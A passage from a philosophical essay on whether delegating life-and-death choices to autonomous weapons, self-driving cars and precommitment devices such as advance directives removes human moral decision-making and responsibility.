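How much this should count is a separate question. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. The figures are invented, but few people would want to defend choosing the soldier when that choice leads to more victims. Purves and colleagues, like Leveringhaus, allow other considerations to outweigh their objection, but they hold that the lack of right reasons always counts against the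 machine.

Even that has odd results, as they acknowledge with the example of landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A more advanced one might tell soldiers from civilians, but it would then be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. The objection therefore applies only to the advanced mine, even though it would be better at sparing civilians.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had made the argument, later conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that it "cuts both ways". A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Garry Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022). He would prefer weapons incapable of acting for a wrong reason even to troops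 who will probably act for a right one. Whether that preference is justified depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. If the sociopath, who kills for no reason, is nearly as troubling as the racist, who kills for a wrong one, the machines' lack of motives is only a small advantage.

People also kill without much reflection. A soldier fires at a movement in a doorway, or a driver swerves before she knows what is in the way. Asaro says that a badly trained operator hurried through a list of targets "may be no better than an automaton". He blames whoever designed the job, and argues that we should not lower the standard for a proper decision just because a system can reduce people to this level.

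That answer is fair when someone has chosen to rush the operator. It is weaker when a car's brakes fail too late for any driver to choose, because nobody imposed that hurry. The view that only people can make moral decisions is therefore a stronger objection to slow, deliberate killing by machines, where a person would have had time to think.

### The dignity of the target

Many campaigners and human rights lawyers say that letting a machine select someone as a target wrongs that person. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand or respect the value of the lives they take, and that they reduce people to data points. Heyns wanted a person to consider each use of force and "sign off" on it, and thought that "bloodless entities" should not decide whether to spill human blood. On this view, leaving the decision to a machine can wrong the person killed even if the killing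 is lawful and a soldier would have done the same.

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, takes the missing blood to stand for a lack of experience. Without experience, a weapon could not appreciate, as another conscious being can, that the man in its sights has his own view of the world and is the main character in his own life. It need not lack concern for life in every sense, since engineers could build a weapon that went to great lengths to avoid killing. Such a weapon might do better than a frightened soldier because it would have no fear for itself and no friends to avenge. Haiden thinks critics are really objecting to the lack of experience, even when they complain that machines don't think.

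Haiden is not convinced that using a machine to kill people violates their dignity. Some object that nobody can plead with a machine, but a weapon that reliably stopped firing when people threw down their arms might be easier to surrender to than soldiers who might torture their prisoners. Others object that sending a machine to kill people expresses contempt for them. Haiden compares this with a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist has some reason to feel slighted, but he might also be glad of a widely read review. Haiden doubts that the disrespect is inevitable, because what the act expresses depends partly on how people interpret it.

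The dignity objection to autonomous weapons may apply to ordinary weapons too. A gunner who shells a map reference knows what death is but has given no thought to the particular man the shell kills. If that man keeps his dignity, it isn't clear why he would lose it when killed by a drone that at least checked whether he was a soldier. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying on dignity. Leveringhaus, who also doubts the objection, distrusts arguments from disgust because people find harmless things disgusting and can be untroubled by serious wrongs.

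### What soldiers grant one another

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why a drone differs from a shell. They start from the usual view that lawfully killing an enemy soldier does not violate his rights. Traditionally this holds whichever side is in the right, a principle philosophers call the moral equality of combatants. Skerker and colleagues explain it as an exchange in which each soldier gives up the right not to be a target and gains permission to target the other side. The exchange comes with the role, without a literal agreement, much as living under a decent government involves letting the police make arrests.

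The exchange works only between people who can have duties. Someone with a permission has to understand its limits and be able to ask whether to use it. A landlord entitled to evict a tenant who has stopped paying may decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. Someone permitted to kill has to understand what a life is worth, and Skerker and colleagues think people learn this from their own case. People know they will die, have projects they have struggled with, and realise that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. Skerker and colleagues do not find it credible that a machine could have any of this, even if it followed the laws of war perfectly.

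On this view, soldiers can't give a machine permission to target them, any more than they could give it to trained dogs or an army of children. The officer can't pass on his own permission either, just as an accountant's permission to read a client's financial papers doesn't entitle him to send them to another firm. When a sophisticated autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier, the officer who deployed it has therefore violated that soldier's rights, even though the soldier was a lawful target.

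This account fits thoughtless soldiers better than the argument about right reasons did, because it requires only that a soldier be able to respond to moral reasons. A submarine officer who fires a missile at people he will never see can still think hard about what he is doing, but he does not have to do so for firing to be permissible.

But the accountant's client could agree to let a second firm see her papers. Soldiers might have good reason to agree to something similar if machines made fewer mistakes and stopped attacking when people surrendered. They could give the enemy officer, who can have duties, permission to use the machine, without granting the machine anything. Skerker and colleagues rule this out because they think that if the machine takes part in picking targets, the officer no longer counts as targeting anyone.

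That answer applies to fewer weapons than it seems to. They concede that an unsophisticated weapon is merely the means by which a person kills, and the officer's drone, which only matches a profile, is probably unsophisticated in this sense. Their objection is to a weapon that is sophisticated enough to do its own targeting but lacks moral understanding. They argue that such a weapon is possible because it could follow the laws of war well just by seeing more accurately and reacting faster than people do. As with the landmines, improving the drone could therefore create an objection that doesn't apply to the cruder version.

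They offer all this as an explanation of why many people find killing by robot grotesque, and they don't expect to persuade anyone who rejects the moral equality of combatants. One of the three admits that death by robot doesn't seem worse than death by terrorist.

### An unfit substitute

Even if they, or Francis, are right about what machines lack, it doesn't follow that anyone has lost free will. Skerker and colleagues mention a business executive who can't hand over his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. If he tried, she would be unfit to decide and the negotiation would probably go badly, but his foolish choice would still be free. The officer who launches the drone is in much the same position. Weizenbaum's "ought" and the two popes' prohibitions presuppose that people can choose whether to delegate, since forbidding it would otherwise be pointless.

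The view also makes it hard to say that free will passes from people to machines. If a machine can't make a moral decision, the drone has not acquired whatever the officer gave up.

Francis did fear a loss of freedom. He told the G7 leaders that there would be no hope for humanity if people could no longer decide about their own lives and had to depend on machines' choices. His example of the prisoner doesn't quite illustrate this, because prisoners don't decide on their own release. The judge does, so if the software's result is final, the judge loses a chance to decide. The prisoner's grievance is instead that no person has judged him.

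Whether the officer still makes a moral decision depends on how specific such a decision has to be. Haiden points out that people still decide to launch the weapon, and that generals far from the battlefield can be moral agents. Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, adds that the weapon needn't deliberate well, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where he can tell beforehand that the harm it does will almost always be permissible. A commander who released it over a stretch of sea with only enemy warships would be making a moral decision about a place and a few hours, but not about any particular sailor.

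Asaro would not accept that as a substitute for considering the lives at stake each time the weapon fires. Francis raised a more practical doubt, saying that neither users nor programmers would fully control advanced AI. If a fishing boat strays into the area and the weapon does something its makers never expected and kills the crew, the commander has decided to take a risk, but it is much less clear that he has decided to kill them.

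## The view that the human decision moves to the design stage

Some philosophers think nobody hands a decision to a machine, because the machine never makes one. On their view, people make all the decisions beforehand, such as when they write a weapon's target profile or settle how a car will behave if it can't stop in time. The commander who released a weapon over a stretch of sea made his decision before it fired, and the engineers who built it made theirs earlier still.

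Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, takes this view further than most. He would judge an autonomous weapon as he would any social institution, and he sees no moral difference between decision procedures that run as software and the same procedures carried out by an office full of workers. He concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The comparison is awkward because any of the workers could refuse an instruction, and Leveringhaus objects that nothing in the weapon can. But Robillard's main claim survives, because an instruction still came from somebody even if nobody is in a position to refuse it.

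### Deciding and designing

A designer chooses a response to a whole class of situations without knowing which of them will arise or who will be in them, while someone deciding on the spot chooses one act in the situation she faces. In 1996, the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a pure case of design, a driverless ambulance that could be programmed either to always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant running into pedestrians, or to never do so. Whoever chose the program would settle in advance what the ambulance did in every emergency.

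Leveringhaus separates the programmer's macro-choice from the machine's micro-choice. In his example, a programmer called Tam makes the macro-choice by setting a weapon to attack enemy combatants. The weapon makes the micro-choice when it attacks one combatant rather than the two others within reach, perhaps for reasons no one can reconstruct. Leveringhaus thinks critics who say a machine should not decide who lives are wrong about the macro-choice, because Tam made it. He grants that they have a point about the micro-choice but doubts that it matters much, since a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't choose which man dies either.

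The mortar comparison works as long as the machine selects targets as haphazardly as a shell falls, but often it won't. If the software attacks whichever combatant it can identify with most confidence, it will tend to kill those standing in the open or moving slowly, which might include men carrying their wounded. Over a thousand strikes, that amounts to a policy, and Tam could have chosen a different one, even if he never thought about it.

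The same thing happens with cars. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet. A program that tries to minimise deaths would steer into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Lin says that such a program "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". As a rule in every car, it would penalise riders for protecting themselves, and some might stop wearing helmets to avoid being the preferred target. If a single driver made the same choice, it would be a sad accident, but it wouldn't have these effects, because riders couldn't predict it and adapt.

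Lin also thinks that a harmful decision is harder to excuse when the person had time to reflect. If a driver is startled by an animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, a prosecutor will probably not charge her, since she acted in a split second and without malice or negligence. Lin expects better decisions from programmers and manufacturers, because they make potentially life-and-death decisions "under no truly urgent time-constraint".

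In his opening example, a car can swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman, and will kill both if it doesn't swerve. If a panicking driver hit the older woman, we couldn't call it discrimination. An engineer who programmed the car to hit her would be discriminating by age, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' code of ethics forbids its members to do. The car moves the same way and the same woman dies in both cases, but the engineer has adopted a principle and has to be able to defend it.

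### Fourteen metres

A driver gives up a decision to the car only to the extent that she could have made it herself. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second) when an obstacle appears 14 metres ahead. Lin puts the reaction time in typical accidents at one to two seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds would travel about 21 metres before braking, so she would hit the obstacle at full speed, half a second before she could do anything. Even a driver who reacted in one second would start braking only about ten centimetres from the obstacle.

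Now suppose a machine is driving, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car covers 2.78 metres before the brakes take hold, leaving 11.22 metres for braking. Its speed on impact, v, is given by v² = u² − 2as, where u is the initial speed, a the deceleration and s the braking distance. Here v² is 13.89² − 2 × 8 × 11.22, or about 13.4, so the car hits the obstacle at roughly 3.7 metres per second, or 13 km/h. It has lost about 93% of its energy of motion, and a person in its path would probably live.

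The machine could also steer. If the tyres gripped as well sideways as they do in braking, the car could move at most 2.6 metres to one side before it reached the obstacle, which is enough to miss a person. But grip that goes into turning isn't available for braking, so the car would reach whatever stood beside the obstacle at close to 50 km/h.

The car can therefore either brake and hit the obstacle gently or swerve fast into a space that may be occupied. The driver would have hit the obstacle before she could choose, so delegation hasn't taken this choice from her. Her last useful decision was about her speed. The choice between braking and swerving is new, and it is made by the people who determine how the car behaves. In this case, handing over the driving increases the number of human decisions about who gets hurt.

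That doesn't hold for slower emergencies, in which a person at the wheel would have had time to think. The car can't always restore the choice by handing back control, either. Lin cites simulator experiments in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to become fully aware of the situation again. The passenger on the long descent has only twenty seconds to choose, so she could run out of time before she understood what she was being asked to decide.

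Some philosophers doubt that the car has much choice either. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports two arguments for this. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going fast enough to make a crash unavoidable is going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that braking hard without veering is always safest if the car is otherwise working normally and people or vehicles are within its braking distance.

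The arithmetic mostly supports Davnall. An impact at 13 km/h is far better than one at nearly 50, so swerving makes sense only if the space beside the car is almost certainly clear. Her argument doesn't cover a car whose brakes have failed, and Lin says braking hard can be the worse option on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. But even if "always brake hard" is the right policy, people have to adopt it. They would be deciding, for every car that runs the software, that whoever is in front takes the impact, however light, rather than whoever is beside the car.

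### A rule for people nobody has met

Philosophers often discuss these choices through the *trolley problem*. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. The bystander must decide alone in seconds, while a car company has years to plan for crashes and involves engineers, managers and lawyers, who work under rules that regulators write. Himmelreich says that trolley cases present an individual choice, when society actually faces a collective one and needs a compromise between people who disagree.

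Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed out two more differences in a 2016 article, which Nyholm restates. The bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas designers have to work with uncertain odds and uncertain harm. And philosophy teachers tell students to set aside who would go to prison, which nobody can ignore after a real crash.

The uncertainty also means that the designers have no particular victim in mind. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out the standard model of choice under risk, which helps show what the designers do decide. The car's software can't determine which of several possible worlds is the actual one. In one world the woman at the kerb steps into the road, and in another she waits. Each action has an outcome in each world. A utility function, u, scores how morally good or bad each outcome is, and a credence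 function, cr, gives each world a probability. The best-known rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all the worlds, of cr(world) × u(outcome in that world).

People set the scores for each outcome at the design stage, and the sensors and software supply the probabilities on the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers score hitting the woman at −100 and braking hard at −2, whether or not she steps out, because the car behind might run into this one. If p is the probability that she steps out, carrying on has an expected utility of −100p, so the car should brake whenever p is above 2%. If the engineers had scored hard braking at −5, the car would have carried on until p reached 5%.

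If the software estimates a 3% chance that the woman will step out, the car brakes under the first set of scores and drives on under the second. The engineers have therefore affected whether she lives, although they know nothing about her. Their decision is like a council's when it raises a speed limit, knowing that more people will die but not which ones. We hold councils responsible for speed limits. But no councillor has considered a particular pedestrian and judged that she should take the risk. Asaro thinks a life-and-death decision in war requires that kind of judgment, and anyone who thinks the same about driving will say that the engineers made no life-and-death decision at the design stage.

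Keeling uses the model to defend trolley cases as an aid to design. Calculating expected utility requires first deciding what counts as utility, and he thinks simplified cases help with this even if no car ever encounters one. He compares them to the ideal gas law. No ideal gases exist, but we can learn a good deal from the law about how real gases behave.

Keeling applies the method to the proposal that a car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, a surgeon ought to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which hardly anyone believes. In a similar driving case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcycle hit the crowd, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but diverting the motorcycle. A policy of minimising harm requires the car to accelerate. Keeling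 thinks that braking must be permissible, and infers that it matters whether the car does harm or only lets it happen. A company that told its engineers only to minimise harm would have decided that this distinction doesn't matter, possibly without noticing.

Other critics think the moment of the crash is too late a point to focus on. Nyholm describes how the novelist Dorothy Allison, given a puzzle about whether to use the only lifeboat to save five people or one, refused to answer and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. Applying her question to traffic puts the human decision even earlier than the design of the car's software, with the people who set the speed limit and decided whether to put a barrier between the cars and the crossing. This is a natural extension of the view that people decide earlier. But if every earlier choice that affected the outcome counts as deciding who dies,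 then road engineers have been making such decisions for a century, and the decision becomes harder to attribute to anyone.

### Programmed or trained

An engineer could set the scores in the braking example by hand. Some philosophers have proposed whole crash programs of this sort. Leben's compares everyone's chance of survival under each available action and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling thinks cars can't follow such programs, because they would need to know how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, and because the usual way of building driving software has no place for explicit rules. He writes that by 2019 the standard approach was to build this software "bottom-up", with neural networks that learn from examples.

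He therefore gives trolley cases a more modest role. Utilitarians distinguish a decision procedure, which is a way of deliberating, from a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right. A doctor can do the most good by being kind and careful, without calculating how much good she is doing. Similarly, engineers can use an account of what matters in a crash to judge a design, even if the car's software doesn't use it. Suppose they run two trained systems through ten thousand simulated emergencies. The first injures fewer people overall, and the second injures fewer people outside the car. Releasing the second is a moral decision about pedestrians' safety, even though no line of code assigns pedestrians a priority.

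However, the engineers' decision is about averages. They may have no idea what either system would do with an obstacle 14 metres ahead, a cyclist to the left and a wet road. If the network stays fixed once it is in the car, its response to that scene is settled when the car leaves the factory, because the same inputs will produce the same output. But nobody has looked at that response, let alone chosen it. Calling a trained system "pre-programmed" can therefore mislead, because the term suggests that people decided on every response that was fixed in advance.

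Andreas Matthias anticipated much of this. *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that programmers have gradually given up control, and he says the programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". In a conventional program, programmers write every statement and can find and correct any error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, they may not know the order in which the program will reach its conclusions, but they can still read the rules. A neural network has no rules to read, only a large table of connection strengths, and people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. A system that goes on learning by trial and error while in use can't be fully tested, because it keeps changing, and it can't learn without making some errors.

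Whether a car belongs near the end of that progression depends on how its maker updates it. Three crashes that Nyholm recounts suggest that makers keep more control than Matthias's picture implies. In 2016 an experimental Google car collided with a bus, and Google promised to change its software to predict the behaviour of buses better. Later that year a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors hadn't properly distinguished from the bright sky, and the man in the car died. Tesla promised to make its sensors better at detecting white trucks. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber stopped testing there for a time. The design stage evidently reopens after every serious accident, even once the car has been sold.

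None of the cars in these crashes had to choose a victim. The human decisions that mattered were about how reliably a car must recognise a truck, or a woman crossing the road, before the company puts it in traffic. Setting that standard is as much a decision about who will live as choosing between a child and a grandmother, and it affects far more people.

At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first when a crash forced a choice about whom to protect. After an outcry, he said that the press had taken his words out of context, and Mercedes insisted that it had made no such decision. The retraction is a slight problem for the view that people decide at the design stage, because a company can sell a car that will respond in some way to such a crash without admitting that it chose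 the response.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody foresaw what a trained machine would do, it may be unfair to hold anybody responsible when it kills someone. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The maker of a device transfers control to its user by providing a manual that specifies what the device will do. For example, if a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

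Machines that learn in use pose a problem for this view. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its behaviour to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. She didn't misuse the lift, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what it would do that day, though it may be able to prove mathematically that the lift's average performance will approach the optimum. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them. He adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be answerable for selling such a lift without proper warnings. Though only a footnote, this concession is important because the decision to sell is the kind of earlier decision that defenders of the design stage have in mind.

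Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war, where he thinks it matters more because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and in any case, a system that learns from experience will do things they neither intended nor foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, but the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls whom it kills. And there is no point in blaming a machine that can't suffer, because nothing we did to it would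 count as punishment.

Sparrow applies the argument only to machines much more independent than those he knew. He grants that the weapons of his time are like long-range artillery, whose shells may land off target but for which the officer who gives the order is still responsible. By that standard, the drone that matches trucks to a profile leaves no gap in responsibility.

Leveringhaus thinks the responsibility gap is easy to close even for more capable weapons. An officer may be unable to predict exactly what the weapon will do and when, but knows that it is likely to do something unforeseen, possibly with terrible results. Deploying it anyway imposes a risk on everyone in the area. Leveringhaus asks how anyone could guarantee that an autonomous submarine won't mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, or that a robot won't learn from one child who throws a stone that children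 in general are threats. He considers deployment reckless in most places where states have recently fought, and recklessness is a familiar kind of fault. He adds that responsibility can also cover future conduct, such as an officer's duty to supervise a weapon, and that states can pay for the damage even if no individual is to blame.

Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar reply in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, using the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy. He drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car when it hits her, but we still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. They say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of a person who rides in an autonomous car. Both know what kinds of accident can happen, even though they can't know when or where.

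This is convincing about the commander but harsh on the passenger, especially one whose employer gives her no other way to get to work. She knows that self-driving cars sometimes hit cyclists, just as anyone who takes a taxi knows that taxis sometimes do. If the important decisions happen at the design stage, most of the responsibility should rest with those who had the time and test results to make them well. Lauwaert and Oimann's conditions allow for that, since designers and manufacturers also know the risks and choose to take them.

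Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow uses it to show that something can be independent enough to escape its commander's control without being responsible for what it does. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that if a child soldier kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who recruited him responsible. They are probably right, but an officer can be fully responsible for creating a danger without having decided that these particular people should die, as in the case of the fishing boat that strays into the commander's stretch of sea.

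Robillard argues that a weapon either is or isn't an agent that can respond to moral reasons. If it is, it bears responsibility itself and may have rights. If it isn't, the people behind it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen. If they couldn't have known, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap encourages engineers to stop examining their own part in what went wrong. That worry is fair, but his either/or seems too quick, since children are agents in some respects and not in others. He does allow that responsibility would come in proportion to the machine's autonomy, though it's hard to say what partial blame would mean for something that can't be punished.

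### When the machine does the harm

Some philosophers treat the machine as the one that does the harm, even though it has no duties and can't understand what a duty is. This makes it hard to say what has happened to the victim, because violating a person's rights normally means breaching a duty to them. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and the car had no duty to her and no engineer was careless, her death begins to look like bad luck, as if she had been struck by lightning. Few would accept that description, because people chose to put the car on the road and someone was profiting from it.

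Here the view that people decide at the design stage has a clear advantage. The company owed the pedestrian a duty of care when it put the car on the road, so she or her family can make a claim against it. The claim need not depend on blame, since people often owe compensation for damage that wasn't their fault. A carmaker could owe it for every death its cars cause, however careful its engineers were.

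The same view also addresses the worry that giving a forbidden act to a machine might make it permissible. In another trolley case, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think this would be wrong. Part of the reason may be the attitude of the person pushing, who treats the man as a mere object for stopping trolleys. A robot would have no such attitude, but somebody would have had to put it on the bridge and set it to push people off, and that person would be using the man in the same way.

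The robot example is easy because the owner is one person with one plan. Real systems have many contributors. For a self-driving car, one team chooses the training data, another decides which simulated emergencies the car must handle, a supplier makes the sensors, and a manager approves the release. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish this kind of shared responsibility from a true responsibility gap. They cite the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. The ship was already unstable, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them had.

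That answers the question of who is to blame better than the question of who decided. On the ferry, nobody decided that the passengers should drown. If forty people each shape a small part of a car's behaviour, and none of them knows how it will respond to an obstacle at 14 metres, then nobody chose that response, even though it results from human choices. Robillard would rightly call this an ordinary problem of collective action, but in such problems a group brings about something that no member decided on. The claim that people still decide, only earlier, is strongest where someone can state the policy and could have set a different one, as with a profile that lists trucks carrying guns or a car that always brakes in a straight line.

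Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a real gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such gaps tend not to last long. Before the Tesla crash, an engineer might have said honestly that no one had considered a white truck against a bright sky. Afterwards, no one in the industry could say that, and a company that left the fault unfixed would be deciding to accept the next death it caused.

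## The view that binding oneself in advance is a use of freedom

The evening before her trip, the passenger in the borrowed car told it to spare pedestrians if a crash became unavoidable. She gave up the chance to decide in the moment, but she may have wanted to. If she knew that fear could make her hold her course towards the crossing, setting the rule beforehand ensured that she did what she thought right. On this view, she acted freely when she set the rule, and she set it in order to remove the later choice.

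Philosophers use the term *precommitment* for deliberately limiting one's own later options. If precommitment is a use of freedom, at least some people who delegate life-and-death decisions to machines are exercising their free will when they do so.

### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song while they row on. The political theorist Jon Elster built an account of precommitment on this story in 1979 and revised it in 2000.

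Verbeek (2007) sets out Elster's definition, on which an agent commits herself at time 1 if her act removes at least one of the options she would otherwise have had at time 2 and adds none. Ulysses could have sailed past the rocks or steered for them, but once he is tied to the mast he can only sail past.

People normally want more options, so their choice to bind themselves needs explaining. According to Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), they do it because they expect passion to carry them away, their preferences to change, or their plans to look different when the time comes. They may attach a penalty to an option, delay it, arrange not to know about it, or remove it, as the passenger's crash rule does.

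Radoilska (2012), in *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements*, describes the same ropes as adding an option. They let Ulysses hear the song and live, when otherwise he could only avoid it or hear it and die. This seems to contradict Elster's definition only because Radoilska and Elster count options at different times. Ulysses has fewer options while the Sirens are singing but more when he plans the voyage, because he can plan to hear the song and survive only if he won't be able to steer for the rocks.

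One objection, which Radoilska takes from van Willigenburg and Delaere, is that a person governs herself only when she carries out her own plan, not when she has merely made it impossible to back out. That seems right about Ulysses during the song, when only the ropes hold him back. But he was governing himself when he ordered the crew to tie him up. Much everyday planning works the same way, as in Radoilska's example of someone who buys a cinema ticket on Tuesday because she knows that by the weekend she will feel like staying at home.

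Binding oneself can also improve self-control. The psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, set out in advance when others could treat her against her will. Radoilska reports that Jamison learned to spot the warning signs herself and that nobody had to enforce the arrangement over the next two decades. A 2008 study found that patients who had signed such agreements had better insight and received almost entirely voluntary treatment, although patients with better insight may have been more likely to sign.

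Ulysses' choice to be tied to the mast is easy to defend for three reasons. He knew what the song would do, he had his own reasons for wanting to hear it and get home, and the ropes would hold him only until the ship had passed. A passenger who taps "accept" on a crash setting she hasn't read doesn't know what it will do. If her employer chose the setting, the reasons aren't hers. And a rule that applied in every car she rode in and that she could never revise would bind her far beyond the danger she had in mind.

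When a person binds herself in advance and later changes her mind, somebody has to decide which wish to follow. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Normally a later order cancels an earlier one. Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, argues that the earlier order has authority only if it expresses the person's enduring values better than the later order does. Ulysses, tied to the mast, still wants to see his home, so the crew should ignore his orders to untie him.

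The passenger's rule passes this test if she merely panics. But suppose that on the morning of the trip her sister asks her to take a baby along. She now thinks the car should protect the child, but she has forgotten about the setting. The rule no longer reflects what she values, so it has lost its authority over her, yet the car will still follow it. Ulysses's rowers couldn't have heard him explain a change of mind either, but they could have untied him if they saw that the mast was on fire. A car responds to that kind of change in circumstances only if somebody has designed it to.

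### A directive for someone who has changed

Patients can bind themselves in advance with an *advance directive*, a set of instructions for their care in case they lose the capacity to decide. Some directives only name a surrogate, a person who will decide for the patient. Others say what should happen, such as no life support in a persistent vegetative state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal view gives such instructions priority. Without them, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgment*. Only if nobody can work that out should the surrogate choose whatever is best for the patient.

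Advance directives are least controversial when the patient is unconscious and has no present wishes that could conflict with them. Dementia cases are harder. The best-known is that of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, whom *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* describes as carefree and always cheerful. Suppose that years earlier she had refused all life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

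The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, would say that her autonomy requires the doctors to withhold the antibiotics. We respect people's choices even when they aren't choosing what is best for themselves, as with smokers who think they ought to stop and patients who give up a scarce treatment so that others can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life, including how it ends, by her own values. If we respected choices only because people usually know what is good for them, a directive would carry little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

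Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is dying and begs while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But he thinks they should refuse if an accident has temporarily deranged the man, and after a transfusion he would recover his reason and be appalled at having had it. The man begs for blood and would regret it in both cases, but only in the first is he capable of overruling his earlier decision when he begs.

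Someone with severe dementia has lost that capacity, so on Dworkin's account her earlier decision stands even if she pleads to live. He calls this consequence austere. Doctors may still have good reasons to treat her, such as common humanity, but he insists that treating her would violate her autonomy.

The comparison with the Witness is weaker than it looks, because he would recover his reason if the doctors gave him blood and could tell them that they had wronged him, while Margo will never be able to say that about the antibiotics. Dworkin later answered, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), that some interests don't depend on anyone being there to feel them satisfied. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has an interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after his death. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia would be of this kind.

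The law professor Rebecca Dresser has opposed Dworkin since the 1980s. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) adds evidence from psychology that people overestimate how badly illness and injury will affect them. Many who become disabled adapt and rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect. Dementia patients may also forget the values that led them to write their directives and come to care about other things.

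This is a serious problem for the requirement that the choice be informed. Circe could tell Ulysses exactly what the song would do, but a healthy woman of fifty who signs a directive has to guess what dementia will be like for her, and her guess is probably too pessimistic. Better information would help, and Dresser recommends accounts by people living with dementia, but she thinks well-informed people would still make mistakes.

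Another difficulty is how much of the earlier person remains. Agnieszka Jaworska, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes the ability to value things from the ability to act on one's values. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on this. Jaworska thinks the patient's present values should then guide her treatment. By Franklin-Hall's test, too, a directive based on a love of independence that the patient has since lost would have little claim to bind her. The directive would have a stronger claim if she no longer valued anything and felt only pleasure and discomfort.

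Dresser also suggested in 1986 that the patient may no longer be the same person, in which case the woman who signed the directive was binding somebody else. Dworkin denies that the patient is a different person, but he accepts that many of his arguments would fail if she were.

So far, people carry out the instructions. Dworkin says we may be unable to refuse someone who pleads for her life, and a nurse who felt that way could give Margo the antibiotics. If a machine controlled the drugs and followed the directive, Margo's decision would be more secure, and nobody at the bedside could relent.

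### Software that guesses what the patient would want

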